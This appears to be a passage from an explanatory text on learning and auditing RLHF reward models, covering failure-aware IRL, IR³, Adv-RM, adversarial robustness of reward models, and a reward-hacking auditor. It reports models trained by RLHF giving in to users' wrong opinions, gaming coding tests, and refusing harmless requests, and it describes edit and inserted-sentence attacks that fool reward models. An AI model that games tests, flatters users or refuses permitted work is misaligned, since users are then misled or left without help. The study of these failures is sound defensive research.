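Each state also contains the full history of the text, which *RL in Name Only?* (2025) treats as a basic assumption of this model. A reward can therefore express rules about combinations of events, like the rule about the two switches. It can still fail to express a rule that covers two separate conversations with the same user, because the states in one conversation don't include the other.

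The size of the reward gap between safe and harmful responses still matters. RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 10 percent of the time and a safe one otherwise. A reward that scores the safe response higher by β separates the two, but the trained model still gives the harmful response 3.9 percent of the time. Reducing this to 1 in 10,000 requires a gap of about 7β.

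Language models have no equivalent of the robot's short list of features. One negative weight on wet floor covered every puddle, but a reward model generalises from one harmful response to another only if its network represents them similarly. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test with 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with one that exploits a weakness of reward models. The pairs cover 13 kinds of exploit, and eight reward models failed badly on some of them. The exploits seemed to involve several directions in a network's internal representation, so penalising a single feature would probably not be enough.

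The verifier is less reliable too. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for bad responses that the reward model Llama-Nemotron 70B scored above ordinary ones. Human judges confirmed 83 percent of these failures, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 percent, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent. A loop that relied on Llama 405B would have discarded most of its real counterexamples. The three judges agreed much more closely on failures of two other reward models, so one test isn't enough to judge a verifier's quality.

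Checking every possible response is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Random sampling can still estimate how often a model fails on ordinary prompts, but that rate may not hold for prompts chosen to elicit a harmful answer.

### Failure-aware IRL

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" in a different sense, to mean a pair of responses that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Neither response has to be unsafe.

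They aim to recover the reward that a model was trained on during RLHF. They first trained four small models of 135 million to 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model they then collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before the training and one from after it. The response from after the training always counts as the better one.

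The algorithm computes the difference in reward for each pair,

Δ = R(later response) − R(earlier response),

and flags the pair as a failure if Δ is below a threshold. Flagged pairs must reach a larger margin than the others, or their errors count for more in the loss. An extra component of the reward learns only from them. The threshold falls during training, so that fewer pairs count as failures towards the end. In a second version, the algorithm also has toxicity labels and flags responses whose reward has the wrong sign.

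The baselines were maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL, which treat all pairs alike. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter model, with the maximum-entropy form of the new method. AUC is the chance that the reward scores a random good example above a random bad one. The last column shows the distance from the true reward, ignoring differences of scale and shift.

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
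|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Without labels, the method was the best classifier, but its learned reward was the furthest from the true reward. This distance result comes from the paper's table, and the text reports the opposite. Forcing near-ties apart probably helps the reward separate responses into two groups but distorts the distances within each group.

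A reward that can sort text is still useful. On 10,000 online comments held out from training, the failure-aware reward classified 82.5 percent correctly, compared with 77.0 percent for maximum-entropy IRL. When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on the failure-aware reward, about 6 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward.

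They also claim that the method makes the reward less ambiguous, and prove that stricter margins shrink the feasible reward set. The proof is correct but gives the claim little support. A flagged pair was already in the data, so it adds no new evidence. For the robot, raising the required margin between the detour and the mixed route from 1 to 5 changes the condition w₁ ≤ −1 to w₁ ≤ −5. Any weights that met the old condition meet the new one when multiplied by 5, so the stricter margin rules out no direction in the cone.

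The experiments don't clearly support the claim either. A less ambiguous reward should make repeated runs agree more closely, but the reported spread in the distance was larger for the failure-aware versions (0.007 to 0.037) than for the baselines (at most 0.003).

Near-ties can also be correct. If both responses in a pair are harmless, a good toxicity reward should score them about equally, yet the algorithm treats the pair as a failure. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one, their method did no better than the baselines and sometimes did slightly worse.

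### IR³: reconstructing what training rewarded

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also compares a model before and after RLHF, but then looks inside the recovered reward for signs of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

They assume that RLHF has reached its optimum, so that each response's probability changed by a factor proportional to exp(R/β). The reward then follows from the change:

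R(x, y) = β ln(π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt x.

Suppose training raised the probability that a model politely refuses a request from 20 to 60 percent, and lowered the probability of a rude answer from 20 to 5 percent. With β = 1, the inferred reward for the polite refusal is ln 3 + ln 4 ≈ 2.5 higher than for the rude answer. If the probability of a harmful answer stayed at 10 percent, its inferred reward lies between the other two. The method recovers what training encouraged, so a harmful answer doesn't stand out if training didn't change its probability.

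The learner doesn't need these probabilities. It receives five responses to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, and learns a reward that picks out the trained model's response i:

P(i) = exp R(x, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp R(x, yⱼ)

With only one response from the original model, this is the ranking loss.

Beigi and colleagues prove that the choices among these responses determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This constant is all that potential shaping can change when only complete responses are scored. It doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable, so a developer can't use one cut-off score to decide which responses are safe. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour.

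To test the reconstruction, they trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to recover each from 50,000 pairs. The rank correlation with the true reward was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five. The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 84 to 88 percent of comparisons. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 48.1 percent of comparisons with the original RLHF models, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. Models trained by plain imitation won 38.5 percent. Direct preference optimisation did slightly better than the recovered rewards, at 49.6 percent, but it trains a model directly on the pairs and so produces no separate reward model to inspect.

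The next step is to break the recovered reward into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, turns the reward into approximately

R = Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + c.

This is the usual weighted sum of features, but the features come from a network and people have to work out afterwards what they mean. Beigi and colleagues then take 100 to 500 responses that people labelled as reward hacking. They flag a feature if its contribution to the reward on these responses is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. They flagged 22 features in a reward that favoured long answers, which reflected habits such as restating a point and adding needless caveats. They flagged 19 in a reward that favoured excessive caution.

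Finally, they retrain the model to rely less on the flagged features. The table compares four ways of doing this against ordinary RLHF and InfoRM, the strongest baseline. The gap is the difference between the flawed reward and the true one in a separate, synthetic test, so a smaller gap means less hacking.

| Method | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 23.4% | 89.8% | 1.86 |
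| InfoRM | 14.5% | 90.5% | 1.08 |
| Ignore the flagged features | 10.8% | 90.8% | 0.62 |
| Penalise them | 8.2% | 91.2% | 0.41 |
| Limit their average | 8.8% | 90.9% | 0.45 |
| Imitate the model's cleanest responses | 11.5% | 90.2% | 0.71 |

All four methods cut needless refusals without making the model more willing to answer harmful requests. But they used labelled examples of the problem, which general baselines such as InfoRM do not, so some of their advantage may come from this extra information. Relying on labelled examples also means that IR³ can find only the kinds of hacking that someone has already recognised, and it finds them after the flawed training has finished.

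### Training on responses that fool the reward

Bukharin and colleagues apply the counterexample loop to the reward model itself. Their method, Adv-RM, searches for responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. This resembles searching where the remaining rewards disagree. They pair each response they find with an ordinary response to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

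The same search stopped working after two rounds. Language models trained on the new reward improved for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional reward before their quality fell. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. The method misses any response that both reward models score too highly. Adding more than about 1,000 of the new pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues suspect was because the examples were too similar.

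The retrained reward was not tested against other kinds of search. It may have learned to recognise the adversarial model's style instead of what makes a response worse, because in every new pair the worse response comes from the adversarial model and the better one from an ordinary model.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward for step-by-step reasoning from expert solutions. To stop the reward from merely recognising the expert's style, they also treat the model's own solutions as good if they reach the expert's answer, and expert solutions with inserted errors as bad. Training on this reward beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and task.

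Their results also show how hard it is to attribute a failure to individual steps. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8 percent when the reward scored each solution only at its last token, but 38.4 percent when it scored every token.

### Do the gains hold against new attacks?

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generated responses that their reward models scored wrongly, used them to add about 10 percent more pairs to the training data, and retrained the models. They then tested the models on responses altered in four ways that were absent from training, such as adding unnecessary words or misspelling harmful ones. The retrained models were more robust on average, though not to changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other.

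Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained versions of a reward model against different families of attack and tested each version against all of them. An attack in the first three families succeeds if small edits make a rejected response score above the preferred one, while an attack in the last succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises a good response's score. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

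| Reward model trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Edits proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

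The combination never included edits proposed by a language model, and the success rate of attacks using such edits barely changed. These attacks did need more edits, 83 on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps to measure such differences, so the success rates are higher than they would be under a tighter limit. Even so, an attacker with enough steps nearly always succeeds against the best of these reward models.

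The more robust reward also improved ordinary training slightly. In comparisons judged by another language model, models trained on it won about 46 percent of the time, lost 39 to 43 percent, and tied the rest.

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and add a separate detector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an "auditor" that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates whether a response is genuine. During RLHF, a low estimate shrinks the reward towards zero. They compared this with retraining the reward model on the same kind of adversarial examples. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

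| Method | Gives in to a user's wrong opinion | Games the tests in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the auditor's examples | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model removed a large part of the problem but left much more of it than the auditor did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix that the language model can eventually get around. However, they also freeze the auditor before RLHF begins, so the auditor doesn't adapt either. Its advantage more likely comes from reading the reward model's internal activity, or from repeated training against an adversary trying to evade it.

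The auditor generalised to some new kinds of failure but not to others. An auditor trained on flattery detected padded answers, and one trained on padded answers detected flattery, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Between either of these and cheating on code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, so Beigi and colleagues conclude that coding needs its own examples.
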